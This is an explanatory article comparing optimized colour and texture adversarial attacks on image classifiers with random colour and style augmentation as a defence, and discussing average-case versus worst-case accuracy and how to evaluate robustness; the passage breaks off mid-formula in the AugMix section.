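# Random colour and style augmentation as a defence against optimized colour and texture attacks

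## Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy on recoloured images

An image classifier is a program, nowadays a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as frog, ship or truck. Developers usually train it on both the original training pictures and altered copies with the same labels, a practice called data augmentation. In random augmentation, the alterations are chosen at random, without regard to where the model fails. Random changes of colour and texture are popular because they tend to raise accuracy on common corruptions, the fixed and randomly generated distortions (noise, blur, fog, contrast change) that researchers use to test classifiers.

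If a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a red truck, it will probably still answer "truck" when every colour is shifted by the same random amount, so that the truck comes out green or violet. But an attacker can try one shift after another and needs only one that fools the classifier. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, measured both situations with the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One random shift of hue fooled the network on a little more than 14% of the images. With up to 1,000 random tries per image, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The attacker used no knowledge of the network's internals, but did draw from a wider range of colourfulness as the tries went on.

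So does training on randomly recoloured pictures protect a model against somebody who searches for the bad recolouring, or only against bad luck?

### Describing a recolouring

A digital photograph stores three numbers per pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), and most classifiers take these numbers as input. HSV converts them into hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, from red at 0 degrees through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red at 360. Saturation is colourfulness, with grey at zero. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers, a rough measure of brightness. Hosseini and Poovendran shifted hue and saturation but kept value unchanged, which preserves much of the light and dark structure that shows an object's shape.

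HSV is easy to explain but matches human vision only loosely. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, though yellow looks far brighter. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, also found the conversion from RGB to HSV hard to differentiate, which hinders attacks that follow gradients. They ran their experiments in RGB and in CIELUV, a colour space in which L is lightness and U and V together determine hue and colourfulness. In CIELUV, the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look, whereas in RGB the match is poor. One of their RGB attacks left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version of the same attack looked fairly natural.

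A colour space and a range for each parameter define a transformation family, the set of altered images that an attacker or an augmentation may produce from one image. For example, allowing any hue and a saturation change of up to a fifth in either direction gives a family with two parameters. The ranges need limits because a classifier's error means little if people can't recognise the object either. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack image as successful only if people give it the same label as the original, the model gives it a different one, and people do not rate it as noticeably more tampered with than ordinary pictures. In its study with 346 participants, three colour attacks and three attacks based on image generators all failed the last requirement. A recoloured truck may still be easy to recognise but look obviously altered, which matters to an attacker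 only if someone looks at the image.

### Loss, PGD and adversarial training

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 0.01 when the right class gets 99% and 4.6 when it gets 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to change each weight. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change the picture to raise the loss. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, though a person would still give it the original label.

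Most research on adversarial examples concerns Lp attacks, which add a small change to the pixel values and bound its size in a norm. Under the L-infinity norm, no value may move by more than a set amount, commonly 4 or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change. Hue shifts fall far outside these bounds. For example, turning pure red into pure green moves two of a pixel's three values by the full 255 steps.

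The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), on which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both an attack and a defence. It starts at a random point in the allowed range, takes a step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went too far, and repeats. (Despite the name, the attacker is climbing.) Mądry and colleagues applied it to pixel values. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, applied it to the parameters of a distortion instead, and this version carries over to colour. Write $A(x,\delta)$ for the image $x$ altered with parameters $\delta$, $\Delta$ for the allowed parameters, $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the right label and $L$ for the loss. One step of size $\alpha$ is then

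$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\Delta}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f(A(x,\delta)),y)\big),$$

where $\Pi_\Delta$ is the move back into the allowed range. Adversarial training runs such an attack against the current weights, trains on the images it produces, and then runs the attack again, because the weights have changed.

### The two accuracies

Let $r$ be the distribution of random recolourings over $\Delta$, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Average-case accuracy is the expected accuracy when chance picks the parameters:

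$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta))=y\}\big].$$

Worst-case accuracy replaces the inner average with a minimum:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta))=y\}\Big].$$

Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right under every alteration in the family, because a single failing recolouring lowers an image's minimum score from 1 to 0. It can never exceed average-case accuracy.

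The two ways of training differ in the same place. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set the objectives side by side for added perturbations. In the notation for recolourings, with weights $w$, random augmentation solves

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(f_w(A(x,\delta)),y)\big]$$

and adversarial training solves

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_w(A(x,\delta)),y)\Big].$$

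Random augmentation lowers the average loss over the family, adversarial training the largest loss (or the largest that its attack can find).

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared average and worst-case accuracy under pixel noise, which has far more parameters than a hue shift. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then tested it with random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value and with AutoAttack, a set of Lp attacks.

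| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under random noise* | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

*Among images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

Training on random noise removed more than half of the errors under random noise but did nothing against the attack. The asterisked middle column counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying it by clean accuracy, to count all test images, gives roughly 93% for the noise-trained network and roughly 84% for the adversarially trained one. Random noise is therefore the better training for average-case accuracy, though it gives no benefit in the worst case. These results are for noise, not colour, and a family of changes with one or two parameters could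 behave differently, but average accuracy alone can't show whether it does.

### A four-degree arc

Suppose a classifier labels each image correctly at every hue except those in a 4-degree arc of the colour wheel, and that the arc's position can differ between images. A random hue falls in the arc with probability 4/360, so average accuracy is 98.9%. Worst-case accuracy is zero, because every image is misclassified at some hue.

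A second classifier might get 1.1% of the images wrong at every hue and the rest right at every hue. Its average-case and worst-case accuracy are then both 98.9%. Classifiers with the same average-case accuracy can differ in worst-case accuracy, because the worst case depends on how the failures are spread across images. For a given average, an attacker benefits most when every image is misclassified at a small fraction of hues.

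The arc also shows why the average loss is a weak signal in training. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 1% inside the arc and 99% outside it. The loss is then 4.6 inside and 0.01 outside, which averages to 0.06 over the wheel. Under random augmentation, this image adds little to the training loss on average, and only one random copy in 90 falls inside the arc. Adversarial training would train on the failing hue, where the loss is 4.6, each time, provided its attack finds the arc.

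Robey and colleagues propose a measure between average and worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct if at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations fool the model. The first classifier scores 100% with $\rho$ at 2% and zero with $\rho$ at 1%. The measure is sensible for a system that faces weather and cheap cameras. But an attacker with time to try many hues can find one that fools the model whether 1% or 50% of them do, and the smaller share only makes the search longer.

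If a share $p$ of the hues fools the model on some image, the image survives $k$ independent random tries with probability $(1-p)^k$. For the 4-degree arc, the image survives ten tries with probability 0.89, a hundred with probability about 0.33, and 400 with probability about 0.01. A tester who stopped at a hundred tries would report a robust accuracy of about 33% for a model whose true robust accuracy is zero. A tester who tried 90 hues in order, one every 4 degrees, would hit every arc.

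### The number depends on the search

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes the same asymmetry. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but they can't establish the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. When an attack finds no failures, a different attack might still find some, so any attack gives only an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy.

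Worst-case accuracy can be far lower than average accuracy. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, and attacked one ordinary network in several ways within the same ranges. The network's accuracy was 76.0% on unaltered images, 63.4% on a single random alteration, 47.8% on the worst of ten, and 31.4% on the worst from a grid of 775 combinations. Two hundred steps of PGD reduced it only to 63.1%, slightly below the result for a single random alteration.

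The gradient attack did badly because the loss, plotted against angle and translation, has many low peaks where the attack gets stuck, and the angles that fool the network lie in scattered intervals. For Lp attacks, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD from 100,000 random starting points ended at nearly the same loss each time. The gradient attack's failure was measured on rotations and translations, not recolourings, but a hue shift has even fewer parameters. Having few parameters makes a grid search practical, and Engstrom and colleagues suspect it also helps explain why gradient attacks get stuck. If a robust accuracy for a colour family was measured with gradient steps alone, it is worth rechecking with a grid search or random tries.

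*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a combination of two refinements of PGD and two other attacks, with fixed settings and automatic checks that the search has converged. Using a fixed set of attacks helps guard against careless testing. But a high score under AutoAttack's Lp bounds is not evidence that a model is robust to changes in hue.

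### Attacking the defended model afresh

In the arc example, an attacker finds a failing hue for each test image and saves the recoloured pictures. The developer then retrains the model with some defence, which moves the arc of failing hues to the other side of the colour wheel on every image. The model now classifies all the saved pictures correctly, and the developer reports 100% accuracy, but worst-case accuracy is still zero because every image still has hues that fail. The score on saved adversarial examples is only an accuracy on fixed images. To estimate worst-case accuracy, the tester has to run the search again on the defended model.

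Carlini and colleagues say the attacker should know how the defence works, have access to all of it, including any processing of the image before classification, and adapt the attack to it. A system that makes fresh random choices for each prediction may keep those choices secret, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. Testing only with the attack used in training is risky, because the model may have adapted to that attack. Some defences only flatten or scramble the gradients, so PGD fails to find adversarial inputs that still exist. The usual warning sign is that a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, though the rotation results show this can also happen on a network with no defence. In both cases, accuracy under the gradient-based attack overstates worst-case accuracy.

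They also recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% under the two combined.

This strictness comes from experience with earlier defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences with attacks designed for each one, on the principle that a claim of robustness needs this kind of strong evaluation. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count, in *AutoAdvExBench*, more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

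## How colour and texture attacks search for a misclassified image

How thoroughly an attacker can search a family of transformations depends largely on how many numbers the attacker has to choose. If each number can take ten values, two numbers give 100 recolourings, five give 100,000 and twelve give a trillion. A developer who trains on random recolourings has to cover the same space, so the number of samples needed grows at the same rate. Published colour attacks use anywhere from two numbers per image to tens of thousands.

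### Two numbers: hue and saturation

The random search of Hosseini and Poovendran chooses only two numbers, a hue shift and a saturation shift for the whole picture. On try $i$ out of 1,000, it draws the hue shift from the whole colour wheel and the saturation shift from between $-i/1000$ and $i/1000$, on a scale where 1 is full colourfulness. The early tries therefore change little except the hue, and washed-out or garish pictures appear only if those tries fail.

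The attack also cut the accuracy of a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against small L-infinity changes, from 87.3% to 8.4%, so robustness to small pixel changes was almost no help against a large hue shift. Training on colour shifts helped far more. A VGG16 network that saw both original and randomly colour-shifted images in every epoch scored 89.9% on unaltered images and 69.1% under the attack, compared with 5.7% under the attack without such training. The random shifts in training covered the attacker's whole range. A thousand tries would miss a 4-degree arc of hues that cause misclassification in only about one in 70,000 images, so the 69.1% is probably not much too high for hue alone, though the search could have missed narrower arcs.

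### Five numbers and an order

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, raise the count to five. Their composite attack shifts the hue, scales the saturation, adds a constant to all pixel values (brightness), multiplies all pixel values by a constant (contrast) and rotates the picture by a few degrees. With saturation $S$ and pixel values $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the four colour changes are

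$$H\to H+\delta_H,\qquad S\to\delta_S\,S,\qquad x\to x+\delta_B,\qquad x\to\delta_C\,x.$$

The attack sets any value outside the scale to the nearest end of the scale. For each change, it starts that change's parameter at a random value in the allowed range, takes ten PGD steps on that parameter alone, and then applies the next change to the altered picture.

The order in which the attack applies its changes affects the resulting image. If brightness adds 0.2 and contrast multiplies by 1.3, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.91 when the brightness change comes first and 0.85 when the contrast change does. Five changes have 120 possible orders, and the attack uses gradients to find a good one. It keeps a square table of weights, one for each change at each position in the order, and builds a blended picture in which all five changes contribute at every position in proportion to their weights.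 It uses the gradient of the loss on this picture to adjust the weights. After rescaling the table so that every row and column sums to 1, the attack assigns each position the change with the largest weight there. On ImageNet, learned orders cut a standard network's accuracy to about 21%, compared with 31% for random orders.

Grid search did well on rotations and translations, but with five changes, trying ten values of each means testing 100,000 pictures for a single order of the changes. Hsiung and colleagues found that their attack was stronger than a grid search and took much less computation. They also tried optimizing all the parameters together, which in principle should do at least as well as optimizing them one at a time. On CIFAR-10, however, it fooled a standard network on only 30.9% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 53.6% for one change at a time.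 The result therefore depends heavily on how the attacker searches, even with only five parameters.

They then used the attack for adversarial training. They started with a network already trained against L-infinity attacks and continued training it on pictures that combined all five changes with a small L-infinity change. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks when the attacker may use only one kind of change.

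| Attack | Allowed change | Standard training | Trained on L-infinity attacks | Trained on composite attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | −180 to 180 degrees | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Saturation | × 0.7 to 1.3 | 72.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 | 69.2% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| Contrast | × 0.7 to 1.3 | 71.8% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Rotation | −10 to 10 degrees | 68.2% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
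| L-infinity (AutoAttack) | 4/255 per value | 0.0% | 28.9% | 20.9% |

Hue does by far the most damage of the five and is the only one with an unrestricted range. Under the hue attack, the standard model scores 50.9% and the model trained on composite attacks scores 51.0%. Composite training shrinks the drop from 25 points to 9, but the model starts 16 points lower, so the training doesn't help someone who cares only about hue attacks. Much of the clean accuracy was probably lost in the earlier L-infinity training, since the network with only that training scores 62.4% on clean images. A model trained on the colour changes alone might keep more of it.

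The composite-trained model pulls ahead once the attacker may combine changes:

| Changes the attacker may combine | Standard training | Trained on composite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| All five | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| All five and L-infinity | 0.0% | 11.8% |

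Attacking saturation, brightness or contrast alone lowers the standard model's accuracy by only 4 to 7 points, and rotation alone lowers it by 8, but adding all four to the hue attack lowers accuracy from 50.9% to 21.1%.

The hue figures may be too high for both models. Hsiung and colleagues set the step size to 2.5 times the width of the range, divided by twice the number of steps. For hue, a ten-step run moves 45 degrees at a time, so it tests at most eleven shifts and may spend several steps going back and forth between two of them. On CIFAR-10, the hue attack fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the images it had classified correctly. Hosseini and Poovendran fooled VGG16 on about the same share with a single random hue shift, and on nearly all images with up to a thousand tries. The networks differ, and the thousand tries changed saturation too, but ten long steps evidently leave much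 of the colour wheel unsearched. Testing a hue every few degrees would show how much the attack misses.

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether the training pictures had to come from an optimized attack. They altered the CIFAR-10 training set once, with random parameters in random orders, and continued the L-infinity adversarial training of an existing network on the altered pictures. Against an attack that applied all five changes in a learned order, an L-infinity-trained network scored 8.1%. Training on the random alterations raised this to 47.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from composite training, which reached 67.8%. Random alterations might have helped more if they had been drawn afresh in every epoch, as is usual in augmentation.

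### Regions, channel mixing and colour curves

A single hue shift that turns a red truck green also turns the driver's face green. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) avoids this by treating parts of the picture separately. It works in Lab, a colour space much like CIELUV, in which L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. The attack leaves L unchanged. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel by the kind of thing it shows, marks people, vegetation, water and sky. People keep their colours, vegetation must stay between green and yellow, and water and sky must stay between green and blue. Everything else may take any colour. By the formula in the paper, the attacker has at most eight numbers to choose, a pair for each of vegetation, water and sky, and one pair for the rest of the picture.

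ColorFool draws these numbers at random and allows larger shifts on later tries. It changed ResNet-50's answer on 91.7% of 3,000 ImageNet pictures. Without the limits on regions it succeeded 94.8% of the time, so keeping faces, grass and sky plausible lowered its success rate by only three points. In the same test the hue and saturation attack succeeded 88.9% of the time.

Another way to get believable colours is to copy them from photographs. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, built a library with 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. Their attack picks one distribution at random for each kind of thing in the picture and mixes them in proportion to the area that each thing covers. It then recolours the whole picture to match the mixture:

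$$x'=T(x-\mu)+\mu'.$$

Here $x$ holds the three colour values of a pixel, $\mu$ is the picture's average colour and $\mu'$ is the average colour of the mixture. The 3×3 matrix $T$ gives the picture the same spread of colours as the mixture. Although the attack draws colours object by object, it applies the same linear change to every pixel, and twelve numbers fully specify that change. Random channel mixing does something similar as an augmentation.

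The attack tries 50 random mixtures and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then takes 15 gradient steps that may move each entry of $T$ by up to 0.2, repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result. In one comparison on the network Inception-v3, adding the gradient steps and the repeats raised the share of pictures on which the attack fooled the model from 51.6% to 83.8%.

Colour-filter attacks work like the curves tool in photo-editing software, with a separate curve for each colour channel. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, give the formula for one of them, Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE). ACE cuts the scale of pixel values into $K$ equal pieces and assigns each piece a number $\Omega_i$, the amount by which the output rises over that piece. With four pieces, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes $\Omega_1+\Omega_2+0.4\,\Omega_3$.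 If every $\Omega_i$ is 1/4, the result is 0.6 again and the picture stays as it was. Gradient steps then minimize

$$\big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i\big)+\nu\sum_i\Big(\Omega_i-\frac1K\Big)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ before conversion to probabilities, and $y$ is the right class. The first term falls as a wrong class overtakes the right one. The second penalizes curves that stray from the original and takes the place of a hard limit. Three channels with $K$ pieces each give the attacker $3K$ numbers.

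### ReColorAdv: a new colour for every old one

ReColorAdv, the attack of Laidlaw and Feizi, can change a pixel's red according to how much blue it contains, which a separate curve for red can't do. It allows any smooth function from old colours to new ones, so pixels of the same colour still change alike wherever they are in the picture. The attacker sets the new colour at each point of a 16×32×32 grid in CIELUV, and the attack interpolates for the colours between grid points. With three values at each of the 16,384 points, the attacker sets about 49,000 numbers. A penalty discourages neighbouring colours from moving in different directions, so these numbers are far from independent. No grid colour may move by more than 6% of the scale along any of the three axes.

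With 300 gradient steps, ReColorAdv reduced a ResNet-32 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%. The attack also alters lightness, so a network that converted every picture to greyscale still fell from 88.3% to 4.1%. Adversarial training on ReColorAdv raised accuracy under the attack to 45.8%. The same kind of model appeared to score 50.2% when the attack used only 100 steps, which again suggests that measured accuracy depends heavily on how thoroughly the attack searches.

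Oddly, a network trained only against small pixel changes, with a form of L-infinity adversarial training called TRADES, did better still, at 59.2%. The hue and saturation attack had left Mądry and colleagues' network, which also had L-infinity training, with 8.4%. The size of the changes probably explains the difference. ReColorAdv makes small changes using many numbers, so it stays fairly close to what L-infinity training covers, while a hue shift makes huge changes using one. A description of an attack therefore needs to include the allowed ranges of its free numbers as well as how many there are.

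Laidlaw and Feizi also combined ReColorAdv with a small L-infinity change and a slight displacement of pixels. Even a network trained on this exact combination classified only 3.6% of the attacked images correctly.

### Colourization and texture transfer

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, set no limit on the change in pixel values. Their colourization attack, cAdv, removes a picture's colours but keeps its lightness, then has a trained colourization network fill the colours in again, using the true colours at selected places as hints. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro describe a version that adjusts the network's weights for each picture, and Yuan and colleagues describe one that adjusts the hints and their positions. In both versions, two pixels that began with the same colour can end up with different ones, which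 ReColorAdv rules out. The attack is restrained mainly by the colourization network, which has learned from ordinary photographs which colours are likely where. Parts of the picture for which only a few colours are likely keep their original ones.

The texture attack, tAdv, takes the texture of another picture and works it into the original by style transfer, a technique that alters a picture until its local patterns resemble those of a second one. Potentially every pixel value changes, which for a picture of 224×224 pixels means about 150,000 numbers. Bhattad and colleagues report high success rates for both attacks on ImageNet, and they used them against image-captioning models as well. (The ImageNet-UA benchmark has an HSV attack and a texture attack of its own.)

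Yuan and colleagues ran six colour attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. Each attack searched for colour changes that would make a ResNet-18 network misclassify a picture. They then tested the resulting pictures on a ResNet-50 network that was not used in the search. The percentages count every wrong answer, including the 16.1% and 7.5% of pictures that the two networks respectively get wrong without any attack.

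| Attack | Numbers to choose | Search | Wrong answers, ResNet-18 | Wrong answers, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 2 | Random tries | 93.4% | 37.0% |
| ColorFool | Up to 8 | Random tries | 93.0% | 22.9% |
| Natural Color Fool | 12 | Random tries, then gradients | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| ACE | 3 per piece of the curve | Gradients | 99.4% | 18.3% |
| ReColorAdv | About 49,000 | Gradients | 98.6% | 38.1% |
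| cAdv | Hints or network weights | Gradients | 100.0% | 41.2% |

Against an undefended network that the attacker can query, adjusting just two numbers is enough for a 93% success rate. Adjusting more numbers adds only a few percentage points, at least partly because there is so little left to gain. The extra numbers could help far more against a defended network. If training has removed most of the failures that a hue shift can cause, an attacker who can adjust 49,000 numbers still has many other changes to try.

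The last column matters to an attacker who has no access to the target network and must practise on another. How much freedom an attack has makes little difference there. ACE succeeds nearly every time on the network it searched against but does worst on the other, where Natural Color Fool, with its twelve numbers, does far better than the rest. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to most of the other attacks restricting their colour changes too tightly to look natural.

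### Do people notice?

Several of these papers support their claims of naturalness with example pictures and automatic scores. ColorFool's pictures scored 5.24 and the originals 5.23 on NIMA, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate a photograph. These scores don't show that ColorFool's pictures look natural, because an attractive picture can still look edited.

For SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online to judge whether images had been modified. They excluded anyone who failed a colour-blindness test or picked out the edited picture in fewer than five of six pairs. Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six attention checks mixed in. Of the 346 people whose ratings counted, 74 saw the hue and saturation attack, 61 saw Natural Color Fool and 61 saw cAdv.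 The other 150 saw attacks based on diffusion models, a type of image generator. Altogether, they gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and as many to attacked ones.

An attack passed only if the ratings showed that the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other. Finding no significant difference was not enough, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real one. All six attacks failed, even Natural Color Fool, which Yuan and colleagues had called imperceptible to humans.

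The test was hard for the attacks to pass because participants knew they were looking for edits. They doubted even the real photographs, which averaged only 0.92 out of 2 in the group that judged the hue and saturation attack. A moderator glancing at thousands of uploads would presumably notice less. The attacked network had also undergone L-infinity adversarial training, so some attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network. The study did not test ColorFool, ACE, ReColorAdv or the composite attack.

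An attack image that looks edited may not raise suspicion either, since so many ordinary photographs are filtered. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro trained a network to imitate common photo filters while also fooling a classifier. They showed 33 people pairs of pictures, one from this network and one from the ordinary filter, for seven seconds each. In 83% of the answers, people saw no difference.

There is less evidence on whether people would still give the recoloured pictures the right label. SCOOTER's participants judged whether a picture looked real and did not say what it showed. Hosseini and Poovendran rely on the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and the trucks and frogs in their examples do remain easy to recognise. Shape is probably enough to tell the ten classes of CIFAR-10 apart. ImageNet, however, has separate classes for lemons and oranges, and a hue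 attack free to choose any colour can make one look almost like the other. A person might also give some of the answers counted as errors under the hue attack, so the measured accuracy for such classes could be too low.

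## How colour jitter, AugMix, PixMix and style transfer change the training images

Training with random augmentation exposes a network only to images that the augmentation can produce. Two colour augmentations can produce very different ranges of images. For example, one may turn a red truck green, while another never shifts it beyond orange. Any comparison with an attack therefore depends on which operations an augmentation uses, how strongly it applies them and how much of the original image remains.

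### Colour jitter

Colour jitter gives each training picture a random brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. *Uncertainty-Aware Semi-Supervised Framework with Supervised Contrastive Learning for Sugarcane Leaf Disease Detection* (2026) writes it in two steps. The first changes every pixel value $I$ to

$$I'=\alpha I+\beta,$$

where the random number $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The second converts the picture to HSV, adds a random shift to the hue and multiplies saturation and value by random factors:

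$$(H,\,S,\,V)\to(H+\Delta H,\ \alpha_S S,\ \alpha_V V).$$

These are nearly the same colour changes as in the composite attack of Hsiung and colleagues, but with random parameters.

Implementations differ in detail. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, applies the four changes in random order. It changes contrast by blending the picture with its average grey level, and saturation by blending it with its own greyscale version. Common settings are 0.4 for brightness, contrast and saturation, and 0.1 for hue. A setting of 0.4 gives a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, while 0.1 for hue gives a random shift of up to a tenth of the colour wheel, or 36 degrees, in either direction.

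With that choice, the hue shifts cover a fifth of the wheel. Pure red can become orange or a pinkish red but never green or blue, so an attacker who may pick any hue can use the four fifths of the wheel that training left out. The colour-shift training that Hosseini and Poovendran tested used the whole wheel, which in torchvision requires the maximum hue setting of 0.5. A developer who reports "training with colour jitter" may have used either range.

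A narrow hue range helps preserve colours that matter to the task. Some plant diseases turn leaves yellow, and a large hue shift can make a sick leaf look green or a healthy one look yellow while the label stays the same. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. Randomly changing hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness makes these models more robust in general, but unrestricted hue changes also alter the true colours of objects, which hurts performance on tasks that depend on colour. For example, a robot that has learned to ignore hue will have trouble telling a red block from a blue one. The paper's method fixes the hue shift at zero and varies only the other four parameters.

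Hue augmentation can also be redundant. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, using test images with inverted HSV colours. Networks trained on random hue variations did worse than the baselines. The paper's explanation is that house numbers already come in so many colours that ordinary training makes the network insensitive to colour.

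### AugMix

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from a dilemma. A single mild operation adds little variety, but several strong ones in a row can degrade a picture until it is hardly recognisable. AugMix therefore runs several short chains of operations side by side and averages the results. For each training picture it

1. draws three chains, each made of one, two or three randomly chosen operations of random strength;
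2. applies each chain to the original picture;
3. averages the three results with random weights that add up to 1;
4. blends this average with the original picture, again with a random weight.

In symbols, with chains $c_1,c_2,c_3$ and weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$,

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

The weights $w_i$ come from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ from a Beta distribution. At the default settings, every set of three weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, and so is every $m$ between 0 and 1. The original image therefore has, on average, half the weight in the final mix.

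In this example, an orange pixel has the RGB values 200, 100 and 50. The first chain solarizes the image, inverting every value above a threshold of 190. The second chain rotates the image, which moves a grey piece of background to the pixel's position. The third posterizes the image, rounding each value down to one of eight levels. The three weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and $m$ is 0.4.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
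|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Chain 1: solarize | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| Chain 2: rotate | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Chain 3: posterize | 192 | 96 | 32 |
| Weighted average of the chains | 109 | 103 | 59 |
| After blending with the original | 145 | 102 | 55 |

Solarizing alone turns the orange pixel green, moving its hue from 20 degrees to 114. After the averaging and blending, the pixel is light brown, with a hue of about 31 degrees. Mixing keeps pictures recognisable, but it also pulls most colours back towards their original values.

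AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for good combinations of augmentations. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues removed five of them: contrast, colour (a saturation change), brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. They wanted to test on ImageNet-C, and training on its distortions would have made the test too easy. They left out noise and blur for the same reason. This is sound practice for a benchmark, but it leaves standard AugMix with no hue-shift or saturation operation, and hue and saturation are the two parameters of the simplest colour attack. The published code has an option to restore the colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness operations.

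Of the nine operations that remain, five only move pixels around (rotation, and shears and shifts in two directions). The other four do change colours:

- **Solarize** inverts pixel values above a threshold.
- **Posterize** reduces the number of levels each colour channel can take.
- **Equalize** spreads the values of each channel evenly over the scale.
- **Autocontrast** stretches each channel so that its darkest value becomes 0 and its brightest 255.

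Equalize and autocontrast treat the three channels separately, so they can remove a colour cast or create one. If all nine operations are equally likely, about 66% of chains contain at least one of the four colour operations (equalize, autocontrast, posterize and solarize), and about 96% of AugMix pictures contain at least one such chain. Colour changes are therefore common in AugMix, but they are limited to a few kinds, none of which rotates every hue in the picture by the same angle.

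The last part of AugMix is a change to the loss. The network classifies the original picture and two independently altered versions of it, which gives three sets of class probabilities $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$ as their average, the loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0,p_1,p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),$$

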